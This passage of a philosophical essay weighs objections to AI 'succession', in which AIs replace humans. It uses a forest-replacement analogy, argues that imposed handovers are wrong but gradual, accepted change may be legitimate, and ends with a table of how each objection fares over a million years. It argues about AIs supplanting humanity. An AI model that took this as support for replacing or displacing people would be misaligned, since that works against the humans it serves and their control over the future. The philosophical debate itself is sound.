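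*Alignment and succession* compares this kind of replacement to replacing a forest with plastic plants and drones. An enthusiast offers a walker this substitute, promising that it will be greener, with more birdsong and more of whatever else the walker says in favour of real trees. The essay argues that we can't list everything we value about forests, or about human life, so a replacement that scores higher on our list may lose something we forgot to include.

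One commenter thought that plastic trees made the case too easy. A real improvement might have redwood-sized trees, walkways between the branches and no mosquitoes. American forests are no longer in their original state, since loggers have cut down 96 per cent of the old redwood forest on the West Coast and a fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut. If someone could suddenly bring back the lost forests, it would be odd to refuse because the change was sudden.

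The commenter is right that a sudden change can be an improvement. But we can judge a forest mainly by the result because trees have no plans and can't refuse a change, whereas people can, and a sudden replacement gives them little chance to. Gradual change is better mostly because it gives each generation time to accept or reject the next step.

Acceptance is hard to judge, partly because people can come to endorse changes they would once have rejected. One of Panickssery's readers said that his 2010 self would have been horrified by what he had become by 2025. He had fought the changes for months but now fully endorsed them. Approval afterwards is too weak a test, since almost any AIs that replaced us would probably approve of the replacement. The people who live before a change have to accept it. Even then, they accept only the next step, and 40,000 acceptable steps could lead to an outcome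 that nobody at the start would have chosen.

They could also lead to something very like an AI, if each generation replaced a little more of its body and brain with artificial parts until no biology was left. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, says that many people who reject AI succession still want posthumans to take over from our species, provided those posthumans are transformed versions of us. Torres considers this outlook dangerous as well. But if gradual acceptance is what matters, the transformed humans could be legitimate heirs even if they were physically indistinguishable from machines built from scratch and imposed on us.

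This objection is therefore to how the handover happens rather than to the AIs that result. Suppose one pine forest grows where loggers felled an oak wood, and an identical one grows where the oaks died out as the climate slowly changed. We can condemn the loggers without thinking any less of the pines. Similarly, an imposed handover would remain wrong however much time passed, but that alone would not make the AIs of the year 1,000,000 worse heirs than humans who had arrived by a gentler route.

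The table sets out how each objection fares at a million years.

| Objection | Does it fade? | Does it separate humans from AIs? |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to Homo sapiens | Yes, as our descendants become a different species | Only while the species lasts |
| Loyalty to a line of birth | No, but descent alone may deserve little loyalty | Yes, unless AIs can count as kin |
| Shared history | The history remains, but becomes a smaller part of the descendants' past | Slightly, because AIs share only the cultural part |
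| Projects that need successors | Ours mostly do, but the last human generation would have its own | Only for projects that AIs could not continue |
| Keeping what already exists | Yes, as both lines change | Not after a million years of change |
| Wrongs to people alive at a handover | No | No, because humans can commit them too and AIs need not |
| Change that people did not accept | No | No, because either line could come about with or without acceptance |
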